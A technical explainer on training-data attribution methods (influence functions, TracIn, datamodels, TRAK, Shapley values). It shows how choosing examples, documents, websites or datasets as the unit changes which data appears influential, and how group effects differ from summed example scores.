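# Choosing the unit of training-data attribution, and how the choice changes the conclusion

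## Training-data attribution and what its scores measure

Training-data attribution estimates how much each part of a model's training data contributed to a particular behaviour, such as the model's answer to one question. A researcher divides the data into parts, which may be single examples, documents, websites or whole datasets, and computes a score for each. Developers use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and put a value on data. The same model and data can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which kind of part the researcher chooses.

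In an invented example, a language model correctly gives the year a certain bridge opened, and two websites in its training data mention that year. A local-history site repeats it on 100 pages in almost the same words, and an encyclopedia gives it on one page with different wording. The model's error on the question is 0.20, where 0 would be a perfect answer. If engineers retrain the model without one of the history site's pages, the error stays at 0.20 because 99 near-copies remain. If they retrain it without the encyclopedia page, the error rises to 0.25. When the unit of attribution is the document, the encyclopedia page therefore matters most and no single history-site page matters. If the engineers instead remove whole websites, the error is 0.25 without the encyclopedia and 0.90 without the history site. When the unit is the website, the history site matters far more than the encyclopedia.

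The numbers are made up, but the pattern is familiar. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that deleting one of several copies probably changes nothing, even when the copies together matter. The attribution unit is the piece of data that receives one score, which is a page in the first count and a website in the second. A partition divides the whole training set into units that do not overlap.

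### Training, loss, gradients and embeddings

The training set is the collection of examples used to train a model. Each example has a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on it. A language model's loss is high when the model assigned low probability to the words that actually came next. The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients on a few examples and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

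An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar items get similar lists. A common choice is the activations of a network's last layer. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe these as a way to shortlist training examples that resemble a test case, using little compute, before anyone calculates scores that need more. Resemblance doesn't always match influence, though. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that a plain comparison of pixels missed training images of 7s that made the model less sure that a test image was a 7.

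### The target and the leave-one-out effect

Attribution explains a single number, called the target, which can be the loss on one answer or the accuracy on a whole test set. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, argue for targets measured over a whole test set because some properties that developers care about, such as fairness, cannot be split into contributions from individual test cases.

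The simplest score is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the target when engineers retrain the model without one unit. Write T(D) for the value of the target after training on the set D. For a unit u,

$$\mathrm{LOO}(u) = T(D \setminus u) - T(D).$$

When the target is a loss, a positive value means that the unit helped, since the loss went up without it. The encyclopedia page scores 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. (Some papers subtract the other way round, which flips the sign and nothing else.)

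Applying this definition to all n units of a training set requires n + 1 training runs, and one run per unit is rarely enough. The starting parameters and the order of the data are partly random, so two models trained on identical data can differ on the same question. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error of one estimate takes about four times as many models. Ley and colleagues doubt that the effect of one example out of billions means much, because a change that small is unlikely to stand out from the noise between runs.

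### Influence functions

Koh and Liang avoided the retraining with a tool from robust statistics. Training, in their set-up, finds the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. Give one example a little extra weight and the best parameters move a little. Deleting the example is the same as changing its weight by −1/n. So the influence function measures how fast the best parameters move as the weight starts to change, then multiplies that rate by the size of the deletion:

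$$\mathrm{LOO}(z_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla T(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The last term in the formula is the gradient of the loss on the training example z_i at the trained parameters, and it gives the direction in which the example's presence or absence pushes them. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the other training examples tightly constrain the parameters and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the gradient of the target then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the target. The result is an influence score, which estimates the example's effect from gradients alone. In practice, engineers never build the full Hessian. They approximate the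 product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the target once, then reuse it for every training example.

This first-order estimate takes the slope at the current weight and extends it in a straight line to deletion. That is a short distance for one example in 55,000 and a much longer one for a website that makes up a tenth of the data.

Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a simple model, a logistic regression trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image and retrained without each in turn, and the predicted and real changes matched closely. But the derivation assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and that training has reached its minimum, and deep networks satisfy neither condition. Hammoudeh and Lowd list several resulting errors. For example, the formula describes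 a small adjustment from the finished model, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch. They also report an argument by Bae and colleagues that influence functions on deep networks come closer to estimating the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near their current values. If that is right, some apparent failures of influence functions come from comparing them with leave-one-out retraining instead of with this other quantity.

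### TracIn

Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, scores training examples by following the training run. In its idealised version, each update uses one example. The method measures the loss on the test case before and after each update and attributes the drop to that example. An example's score is the sum of these drops over every update that used it, so the scores of all examples sum exactly to the total fall in the test case's loss over training.

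That bookkeeping would require engineers to know the test case before training began. The practical version works afterwards, from checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved along the way. At each checkpoint i it multiplies the gradient of the training example z by the gradient of the test case z′, term by term, sums the products and scales by the step size η:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i).$$

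A positive product means a training step on z would also have lowered the loss on z′. The same sum can run over all examples in a dataset, as in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, reasoning that a mislabelled image is an outlier, so the model has to learn its label mostly from that image. TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and one other method found fewer than half. Which wrong labels it found depended on the checkpoint. The 30th checkpoint picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs and the 150th more trucks, probably because the model learns different classes at different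 times. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names the reliance on selected checkpoints as the main reason the method loses accuracy.

TracIn scores copies differently from leave-one-out. In the bridge case, the history site's 100 pages have almost the same gradients, so they get almost the same scores, and those scores need not be zero. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage. It also means a positive TracIn score doesn't predict the effect of deleting the page.

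### Datamodels and TRAK

Another family of methods goes back to retraining but removes many examples at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, drew random subsets of a training set, trained a model on each and recorded the target. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the target from one fact per training example, whether it was in the subset or not:

$$T(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{z_i \in S} w_i.$$

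The weight w_i is the example's score, roughly the average change in the target when the example joins a random subset. Estimating the scores for CIFAR-10 took 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. Predictions from these scores for new random halves correlated with the real results at above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen by their scores (0.4% of the set) was enough to make models misclassify the image.

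The use of random subsets limits what such scores can measure. A random half of the data would contain about 50 of the history site's 100 pages, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 10³⁰, so no feasible number of random halves would include a model trained on none of the site's pages. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that, in general, random subsets that leave out an entire group become geometrically rarer as the group grows.

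In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned the same idea into a test for any attribution method. The test is to retrain on random subsets of the training data, predict each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results, called the linear datamodeling score. Their method, also called TRAK, needs only a handful of trained models. It replaces the network with a simpler model built from its gradients, compresses those gradients with random projections, and applies a long-known formula for how removing an example changes a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels at 100 to 1,000 times the speed, and it predicted the results of retraining far better than TracIn or influence functions did.

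Datamodels, TRAK and the test itself all assume that the effects of examples add up, which isn't true in the bridge case, for example. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly and build on it. They train small add-ons that mimic how a language model would shift after training on each of up to 1,000 subsets, then use the add-ons to infer scores for as many as 11.4 million individual examples.

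### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). It needs a utility function V(S), which gives the performance of a model trained on any chosen subset S of the data. A unit's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the units could join the training set. For n units,

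$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \big].$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% without documents A and B, 70% with A alone, 60% with B alone and 75% with both. If A is added first, it adds 20 points and B then adds 5. If B is added first, it adds 10 points and A then adds 15. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values, 17.5 points for A and 7.5 for B, which sum to the full gain of 25. The leave-one-out effects, measured as the accuracy lost when one document is removed from the pair, are 15 points for A and 5 for B, which leaves 5 points of the gain unassigned.

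Now suppose a and b are exact copies, and accuracy is 70% whether the model trains on one or both. Each then has a leave-one-out effect of zero but a Shapley value of 10 points.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a model for every subset of the units, and n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders, adding one unit at a time and recording how each addition changes performance. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the estimates usually need about as many orders as there are units, with a training run at every step. The averaging rule can also be changed. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, while the related Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite work in which Banzhaf rankings varied less with the randomness of training.

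### The unit is part of the question

Each of these scores measures the effect of removing a unit of training data or changing its weight. Leave-one-out removes the unit from the full training set, the influence function changes its weight slightly, and datamodels and Shapley values average over smaller training sets. TracIn fits this description less neatly, but Garima and colleagues interpret its score as an approximation of the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each saved checkpoint.

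None of the definitions specifies what counts as a unit. In *Data Shapley*, a source of data may be one example or a set of them, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) likewise allows either individual data points or whole sources as the players. Dagli and colleagues define the effect of removing any subset, and leave-one-out is the case where the subset has one member. Ley and colleagues include the partition in the definition of the score.

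So an engineer who switches from pages to websites is asking a different question, even if the model, data, target and method stay the same. The encyclopedia ranks first when scores measure the effect of removing a single page, at 0.05 against 0 for any page of the history site, but the history site ranks first when they measure the effect of removing a whole website, at 0.70 against 0.05. Both rankings are correct, and adding up the page scores does not recover the website ranking, because all 100 of the history site's pages score 0.

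## The units available, from single examples to whole websites

Which ranking to use in the bridge example depends on what someone plans to do with the result. If the owner of the history site withdraws permission to use it, the developer has to remove all 100 pages, so the website's score matters. If the owner asks for the removal of a single page, the relevant score is that page's, which is 0. Choosing a unit therefore means first naming the decision, then finding the piece of data that someone will delete, pay for, relabel or down-weight (show to the model less often).

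*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar case for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. It argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for decisions about pretraining data. It adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the ones it should train on next.

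*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) shows how the unit changes with the decision. The team assembled about eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two language models, both called Comma, on a filtered version. They judged the licences of web pages one website at a time, because people can check the 1,000 largest sites by hand but not 51 million pages, and they kept 537 of those sites. For YouTube transcripts they chose channels, and for code they looked at the licences of whole repositories. Their quality filters worked on single documents. To decide how often the models would see each kind of text, they compared whole sources by training a small model on each one that was large enough. With patents, for example, a score for the whole source would help set its weight, but deciding which patents to discard would require scores for individual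 patents.

| Unit | What defines it | Who controls it | Sizes | Unclear boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example or training sequence | One labelled item, or a fixed length of text | The developer | Equal for sequences | A sequence can hold many documents or part of one |
| Document | One record in the corpus | The author writes it; the corpus builder decides where it ends | Differ several hundredfold | Threads, chat logs, books |
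| URL | A web address | The site's operator | Similar to documents | Text changes between visits; copies sit at other addresses |
| Website | A host name | The operator, though users may write the text | A few huge, most tiny | Subdomains, hosting platforms |
| Dataset | A name in the training recipe | Its compiler | Extremely uneven | Datasets contain other datasets |
| Class | A label such as a language | Whoever assigns the label | Equal in some benchmarks, extremely uneven for languages | Several labels, or a wrong one |
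| Learned cluster | An algorithm's measure of similarity | The engineer who runs it | Depend on the settings | The cut-off for "similar" |

### Examples and training sequences

In image classification, an example is one picture with its label. The example is the natural unit for relabelling because a person corrects labels one at a time.

Language models complicate this because they train on sequences of a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), which engineers make by cutting and joining texts. The Comma models used sequences of 4,096 tokens. The average abstract of a scientific paper in the Common Pile has about 240 tokens, so a score for one sequence can cover 17 unrelated abstracts. The average record of a sitting of the British parliament has about 50,000 tokens, so a score for one sequence can cover only a twelfth of it.

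The way engineers join documents into training sequences also affects attribution. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, began every 8,192-token sequence with a new document, even though this discarded some text. Part of a document can therefore be in the corpus without being used in training. They also prevented the model from attending to one document while predicting the next one in the same sequence. Otherwise, a document's gradient depends partly on whichever documents come before it.

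Sequences are all the same length, which makes their scores easy to compare. But no author or publisher knows which sequences contain their text, and few decisions are made about individual sequences.

### Documents

A document is one record in the corpus, and whoever builds the corpus decides where it ends. In the Common Pile, a Stack Exchange question and all its answers and comments form one document, though many people may have written them. A full day of messages in one chat channel is also one document. If one participant asks for their words to be deleted, the document is too large a unit.

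The convention for dividing books into documents can vary widely within one corpus. Project Gutenberg's roughly 75,000 books became about 72,000 documents, or close to one per book. PressBooks, a catalogue of a little over 8,000 open-access books, became 107,000 documents, well over ten per book. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's 42 million documents average about 2,300 bytes each, roughly a printed page. Removing one document can therefore mean removing a novel or a page, and a ranking of documents from all three collections partly reflects how each collection was divided.

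One document can also reach the model many times. The one-trillion-token Comma run repeated most sources six times. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found that models improved when some documents in *FineWeb2*, a web corpus of 5 billion non-English documents, appeared up to ten times. Deleting such a document means deleting every occurrence.

Rewritten text makes it harder to decide whether two documents are the same unit. *DataDignity* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's answers back to its training documents, trained existing models further on invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Rewrites that preserve the source share its identifier, and an attribution method gets credit for finding any version. That rule suits someone who wants to know where information came from, but it suits deletion less well, because an engineer who removes only the version the method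 found would leave the others in place.

### URLs

A URL is the address of one page. Crawlers (programs that download web pages) record it automatically, so many corpora keep it. The site's operator controls what appears at that address.

The text at a URL changes over time. The Common Pile draws on 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. The counts for the individual snapshots add up to 259.7 million documents, while the released source contains 51.1 million. Repeated pages probably explain much of the gap, because the pipeline removes repeated URLs and near-duplicates, and Kandpal and colleagues noticed more duplication as they added snapshots. A score for a URL may therefore belong to one of several versions of the page. The corpus's GitHub discussions also come from an archive that records comments as first posted, so the text at the same URL today may have been edited.

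Copying causes the opposite difficulty, because one text can have several URLs. Penedo and colleagues searched 96 snapshots for near-duplicates, kept one document from each group, and recorded the group's size. The URL they kept may not be the original publisher's. A newspaper could search the corpus for its own URLs and find none, even though its article was in the training data under the URL of a site that copied it.

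### Websites

A website is usually defined by its host name, such as en.wikipedia.org. Gao and colleagues counted the hosts in DCLM, an openly available corpus of filtered web text. The largest 0.2% of hosts, each with more than about 1,000 documents, supply 41.6% of the documents, and the largest 2% supply 65.1%. The other 98% supply the rest, with at most about 100 documents each. The largest host, English Wikipedia, supplies only 0.256% of the documents.

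For most websites, removing the whole site is not very different from removing a few pages, and the noise between training runs may hide the effect. Ranking websites by total effect will also tend to put the big ones near the top.

Host names can divide a network that is better treated as one unit. In DCLM's list of the 50 largest hosts, Stack Overflow is second with 0.240% of documents. Super User, Server Fault, Ask Ubuntu, MathOverflow and the network's mathematics site appear separately, although all six belong to the Stack Exchange network. Together they supply 0.605% of documents, more than twice English Wikipedia's share. Treating the six as one unit makes sense for deciding whether to license the whole network, but they should be kept apart to find out where a model learned mathematics.

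Large platforms have the reverse problem, because one site holds many people's writing. The Common Pile's 1.1 million YouTube transcripts come from more than 2,000 channels, all on one website. Its collection of GitHub discussions began with 19 million repositories. DCLM's largest hosts include fanfiction.net and Reddit, where users write the text. A score for such a host measures the whole platform and may be useless for a decision about one author. The website is a better unit for the 20 news outlets in the Common Pile, where each site belongs to one publisher.

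Some evidence suggests that host names mark real differences in the text. Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.6 billion parameters with a label at the start of each document, then removed the labels for the last tenth of training. Average accuracy on ten tests was 55.7% without labels, 56.2% with suffixes such as "org", 56.7% with host names and 56.8% with full URLs. Replacing each host name with a random string also gave 56.7%, so the gain came from the grouping, not from the names' meaning. Each result comes from one run, but three runs of the unlabelled model differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The experiment measured training efficiency rather than attribution, but it suggests that hosts group documents in a way the model can use and that suffixes are too coarse.

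### Datasets

A dataset is a collection that appears under one name in the training recipe. Developers decide how much of each to use, so it is the obvious unit for down-weighting.

A source's size depends on whether one counts documents, bytes or training tokens. In the filtered Common Pile, scientific papers from a collection called peS2o make up 2.6% of the documents and 9.9% of the bytes. They account for 27.4% of the training tokens in the one-trillion-token Comma run because the run repeated them six times. American patents make up 36% of the bytes but only 4.1% of the tokens, since the run used only a quarter of them. A set of 655 design documents for the Python programming language supplies just 0.002% of the tokens. Leaving out peS2o changes more than a quarter of the training tokens, while leaving out the Python documents changes almost none, so the two sources' scores are hard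 to compare without some correction for size.

Datasets also contain other datasets. One of the 30 sources is a selection of openly licensed task data, which includes parts of larger collections such as Flan and OIG. Both collections contain versions of SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. A developer therefore cannot remove SQuAD by deleting one named dataset, and a score for the whole task-data source does not isolate SQuAD's contribution. The sources also overlap, since Wikipedia itself is part of another source, and some scientific papers appear in full in one source and as abstracts in another.

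Control of a web collection is also split. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the licence on a collection such as FineWeb covers the collection but not the documents in it, whose copyright stays with their authors. The compiler can withdraw the collection but cannot grant rights to the text.

A recorded source may also work better as a unit than a division made afterwards. *Traceprop* (2026) adds up example scores for each source in a table of records and checks whether the top-ranked source is the right one. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, its precision was 0.63, against 0.47 for a simpler baseline, and it beat the baseline by four to five points on two sets of loan data. These three datasets combine records from several real sources. On Bank Marketing, a single survey-style table that the researchers divided later, the method scored about two points below the baseline.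 Four datasets are too few to show that the artificial division caused the lower score.

### Classes

A class is a set of examples with the same label. In CIFAR-10, every class has 5,000 training images, which makes class scores easy to compare. Text labels are rarely this regular. The training split of peS2o contains about 6.3 million papers, but the counts for its 23 fields of study add up to 9.3 million because a paper can belong to several fields. Removing the medicine papers therefore also removes many biology papers.

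Of the labels used to group documents, language gives the most extreme differences in group size. FineWeb2 has 1,868 language-script pairs, each a language in one writing system. Only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. A classifier assigns the labels, and the developers choose how confident it must be. For Swahili, the best-performing threshold removed almost 65% of the data. Penedo and colleagues report that text in a large language is often mislabeled as a small, closely related one, and that such text sometimes makes up more than 90% of the small language's supposed data. They filtered the affected languages again, but a score for a language always depends partly on the classifier.

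A language label can also overlap with a type of source. In 1,320 of the pairs, about 70%, more than half the documents come from Wikipedia or from sites devoted to the Bible. If a researcher removes one of these languages and the model gets worse at translating it, the researcher can't tell whether the cause was losing text in that language or losing religious or encyclopedic text. Removing the whole Wikipedia website would raise the same problem, because it could take away most of the data for some languages.

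### Learned clusters

An algorithm can instead group similar content into clusters, which helps when no recorded label matches the question. An engineer can remove or down-weight a cluster, but it has no owner outside the project and disappears if the engineer changes the clustering settings.

Near-duplicates form the most concrete kind of group, but even they depend on a cut-off. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents anywhere in the corpus as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word runs, but used an 80% cut-off for web pages. Two versions of a press release with 85% overlap could count as one text under the lower cut-off and two under the higher.

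Topics are a broader kind of group. Gao and colleagues asked a language model to describe each document in a few words, such as "gaming forum". Labelling documents by topic worked about as well as labelling them by host, at 56.6% against 56.7%. But generating the topics took about as much computing as training the model. The topics were also based on only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so a long book was labelled by its opening pages.

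### What developers disclose

An outsider can use only the units that the developer reveals. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 requirements about pretraining. Of the 27 releases that included the model's parameters but little of the material behind them, 23 gave the size of the training data. Only five adequately explained how the developers acquired the data, and none gave a sufficient breakdown by domain, or kind of content. Newer documentation can also reveal less. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, but the reports on later versions had no equivalent list. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, which both researchers then checked, so small differences between models deserve less weight than these large gaps.

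Laws have so far produced only partial information. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes Google's statement as brief and Anthropic's as the most detailed, but finds none of the disclosures specific enough to change training data practices. A lawsuit challenges the act on the grounds that it would show competitors how companies such as xAI train their models.

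The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for such summaries in the European Union. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they include the names of the crawlers, the collection period and a list of all large public datasets. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that developers must also name the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If other corpora are as uneven as DCLM, a 10% list would cover most of the scraped text while omitting 90% of the domains.

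With such a list, outsiders could use the website as a unit of attribution, but a scraped page may not end up in the training data. Filtering, for example, reduced the Common Pile's web documents from 51.1 million to 6.9 million. The summaries also leave some datasets unnamed, because developers may describe private datasets obtained from third parties in general terms unless their use is already public.

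Publishing the data makes many more units available, and all 14 open-source releases in Islam and Zaman's audit gave enough information to reproduce their data. But even open collections can lack labels. Common Corpus does not keep complete licence information for every document, so researchers cannot reliably group all its text by licence.

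## Scoring a group by adding example scores or by removing the group

Once someone has chosen websites or datasets as the unit, each group still needs a score, and there are two basic ways to get one. An engineer can score every training example and add up the scores of the examples in the group. Or the engineer can retrain the model without the whole group G and record how much the target changes, which gives the group removal effect:

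$$\mathrm{GRE}(G) = T(D \setminus G) - T(D).$$

Adding example scores takes far less compute than removing the group. Once every example has an influence score, an engineer can score a million websites just by adding, then regroup the same scores by dataset. Removal takes at least one new training run per group, and usually several.

The two can disagree completely, as they do for the history site in the bridge example.

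### Why influence scores add up and retraining effects don't

Reducing the weight of a group very slightly moves the best parameters by the sum of the movements that its members would cause one at a time. The influence function's straight-line estimate for the group is therefore a plain sum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla T(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{z_i \in G} \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta) \;=\; \sum_{z_i \in G} \mathrm{influence}(z_i).$$

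Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining. The Hessian H in the formula describes the whole training set, including the examples to be removed. When the model is actually retrained without them, the remaining examples may constrain it quite differently than the full set did.

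Estimating a mean shows the gap exactly. Suppose the model is a single number, chosen to minimise the average squared distance to the training data, and the target is that number. The best choice is the mean, μ. Now take a group that makes up a fraction f of the data and whose own average is μ + d. If m is the average of everything else, then μ = f(μ + d) + (1 − f)m, and solving for m gives

$$m = \mu - \frac{f}{1-f}\,d.$$

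If a model is the mean of n training examples, and a group makes up a fraction f of them with a mean that differs from the overall mean by d, then removing the group shifts the model by f/(1 − f) times d. The influence function scores each example as its deviation from the overall mean divided by n, so adding the scores over the group gives only f times d.

Take 100 numbers with a mean of 10. Group A contains 50 of them and averages 11, group B contains 10 and averages 16, and the other 40 average 7.25.

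| Group | Fraction f | Deviation d | Summed influence | Real shift on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Adding up the example scores ranks B first, but removing each group ranks A first. The influence function subtracts the group's deviations from the total but still divides by 100, whereas removing A leaves only 50 numbers, so each counts twice as much. More accurate example scores wouldn't help, because even the exact leave-one-out effects, which are deviations divided by 99, add up to 0.51 for A and 0.61 for B.

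### Koh and colleagues' test on real data

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, by Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), is the founding study of summed influence on large groups. They trained logistic regression models, with a penalty on large weights, on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples. The tasks were predicting hospital readmissions, detecting spam, telling dogs from fish, recognising handwritten digits, and deciding whether a sentence describes a chemical as the cause of a disease.

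The researchers tried to find groups for which adding example scores would poorly approximate the effect of removing the group. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and most contained similar examples. Some of these groups shared feature values, while others came from a single class or from clusters of similar features or gradients. The researchers also tested random groups and groups of the examples with the largest positive or negative influence on one test case. They built about 1,700 groups for most datasets and retrained the model without each one.

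Summed influence put the groups in nearly the same order as their real effects, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The sums were often far from the real effects in size. They were usually too small, though not reliably so for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test case.

This result may differ from the mean example because group A there held half the data. For a group of at most 25%, the factor 1/(1 − f) is at most 1.33, so two such groups can change order only if the larger sum exceeds the smaller by less than a third. This may partly explain why the rankings survived, although the errors in logistic regression can be much larger than this factor.

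Koh and colleagues then turned to groups that arose naturally. In the chemical data, they grouped sentences by which of 28 automatic rules had labelled them. Summed influence ranked the rules almost exactly as removing each group did. A rule's influence rose with the number of sentences it labelled, but not with its accuracy. They also grouped 392,702 sentence pairs by which of 380 crowdworkers had written them. Here the rank correlation between summed influence and the effect of removal was 0.77 to 0.86, and the number of pairs a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. The model for this task was weak, with 50.4% accuracy on a choice among three answers.

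Their theory doesn't guarantee any of this. It compares influence with a better estimate, the Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss on the data that remain after removal. The Newton step came close to the real effects on most of the datasets, so the question becomes how far influence can stray from it. For c identical copies of one example, with the model's output on a test case as the target, the relation is

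$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{summed influence}}{1 - c\,a},$$

where a is roughly the share of the evidence in the example's direction that one copy supplies. If the copies supply nearly all of it, c·a is close to 1 and summed influence falls far short. (For the mean, c·a is just the fraction f.) A strong penalty on large weights keeps the denominator away from 0.

Koh and colleagues used this to build counterexamples. In one, the copies lie in two perpendicular directions, with a large correction in one and a small correction in the other, so a group with a low summed score can have a large effect. In another, they chose pairs of points and a test case so that influence and the Newton estimate could have opposite signs. They concluded that the strong correlations must depend on unidentified properties of real datasets, and they left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks.

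### Basu and colleagues' second-order correction

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, replaced the straight line with a curve. Let s be the change in the parameters that summed influence predicts when a group G with fraction f of the data goes. Their corrected estimate is

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{1-f}\,s \;-\; \frac{f}{(1-f)^2}\left(I - H^{-1}H_G\right)s,$$

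where I is the identity matrix and H_G is the average curvature of the group's own examples. The first term accounts for the extra weight that the remaining examples gain. The second corrects for any difference in curvature between the group and the whole dataset. In the mean example every number has the same curvature, so the second term is zero and the first gives the exact answers, 1.0 for A and 0.67 for B.

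The correction takes only one more multiplication by a Hessian, which needs little compute compared with retraining. But a group's corrected score is no longer the sum of its examples' scores, so changing the partition means recalculating the scores, and finding the most influential group means solving an optimisation problem instead of sorting examples.

On MNIST digits, with logistic regression and mainly one misclassified test image, the correction helped most where the first-order estimate was weakest. It raised the estimate's correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half the training images were removed, and by at least 15% at every size for groups drawn from one class. It hardly changed the correlation for small random groups. On a small neural network, neither the first-order nor the corrected estimate correlated significantly with retraining.

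### Groups whose members amplify or cancel one another

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, asked which examples have the greatest effect when removed together. They showed that scoring each example separately and choosing the highest-scoring ones can fail to find this group, even for linear regression with perfect leave-one-out scores.

One cause is amplification, where removing a group has much more effect than its members' separate effects added together. It depends on leverage, h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example pulls the model's prediction for itself. If a linear regression's training set has c copies of an example, then

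$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}.$$

With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09 each, the ratio is 91, while summing would give 10.

The other cause is cancellation. Removing either of two examples alone may raise the target, yet removing both may raise it less than removing just one. Once the model is refitted without the first example, removing the second lowers the target, so the second example's original score is misleading. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) uses "masked" for the related case in which an example looks unimportant until others are removed.

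A better search removes the top example, refits the model, scores the rest again and repeats. Hu and colleagues tested this on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, and at every size they tried it found groups with more influence than those found by one-pass sorting. It still fails on some groups of copies, because the most influential single example may not belong to the most influential group, and the method never puts back the first example it removed. It also needs a new fit for every example it removes, which rules it out for large models.

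Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodeling score. A method may do well because it fits the test's assumption of additivity, even if another method describes groups better.

### Deep networks

Evidence that summing works for neural networks comes mostly from random groups. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) tested summed influence on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. For each of several group sizes up to 200 nodes, it compared the predicted and real changes in loss for 100 random groups. The correlation was slightly lower for groups than for single nodes, but it stayed above 0.75. Random groups are the easy case because removing one leaves a dataset much like the full one.

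Heo and colleagues made the test harder by choosing groups of similar examples. They used six combinations of dataset and model, with models from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network, and retrained from scratch without each group. The rank correlation between summed influence and the actual effect of removing the group ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as summed influence. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable.

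Their own method keeps the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move but allows the target to follow a curve as they move. This adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is large when both push the model in similar directions. The method had the highest correlation in all six settings, up to 0.67 above summed influence. It corrects a different error from the one in the mean example, where the target is a straight-line function of the parameter, so the new term is zero and B still ranks first. In the experiments, using both corrections together either changed little or made the results much worse, although in principle it should cover both errors.

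When data is added, the error goes the other way. The sum of the example scores is too high because two near-copies that each look helpful add little more together than one does alone. Heo and colleagues compared several methods for picking 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Across seven tasks, the model's average score was 57.3 with the examples that had the highest influence scores, 63.0 with random ones and 66.9 with their method. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 19.4 with the highest-influence examples and 46.8 with random ones.

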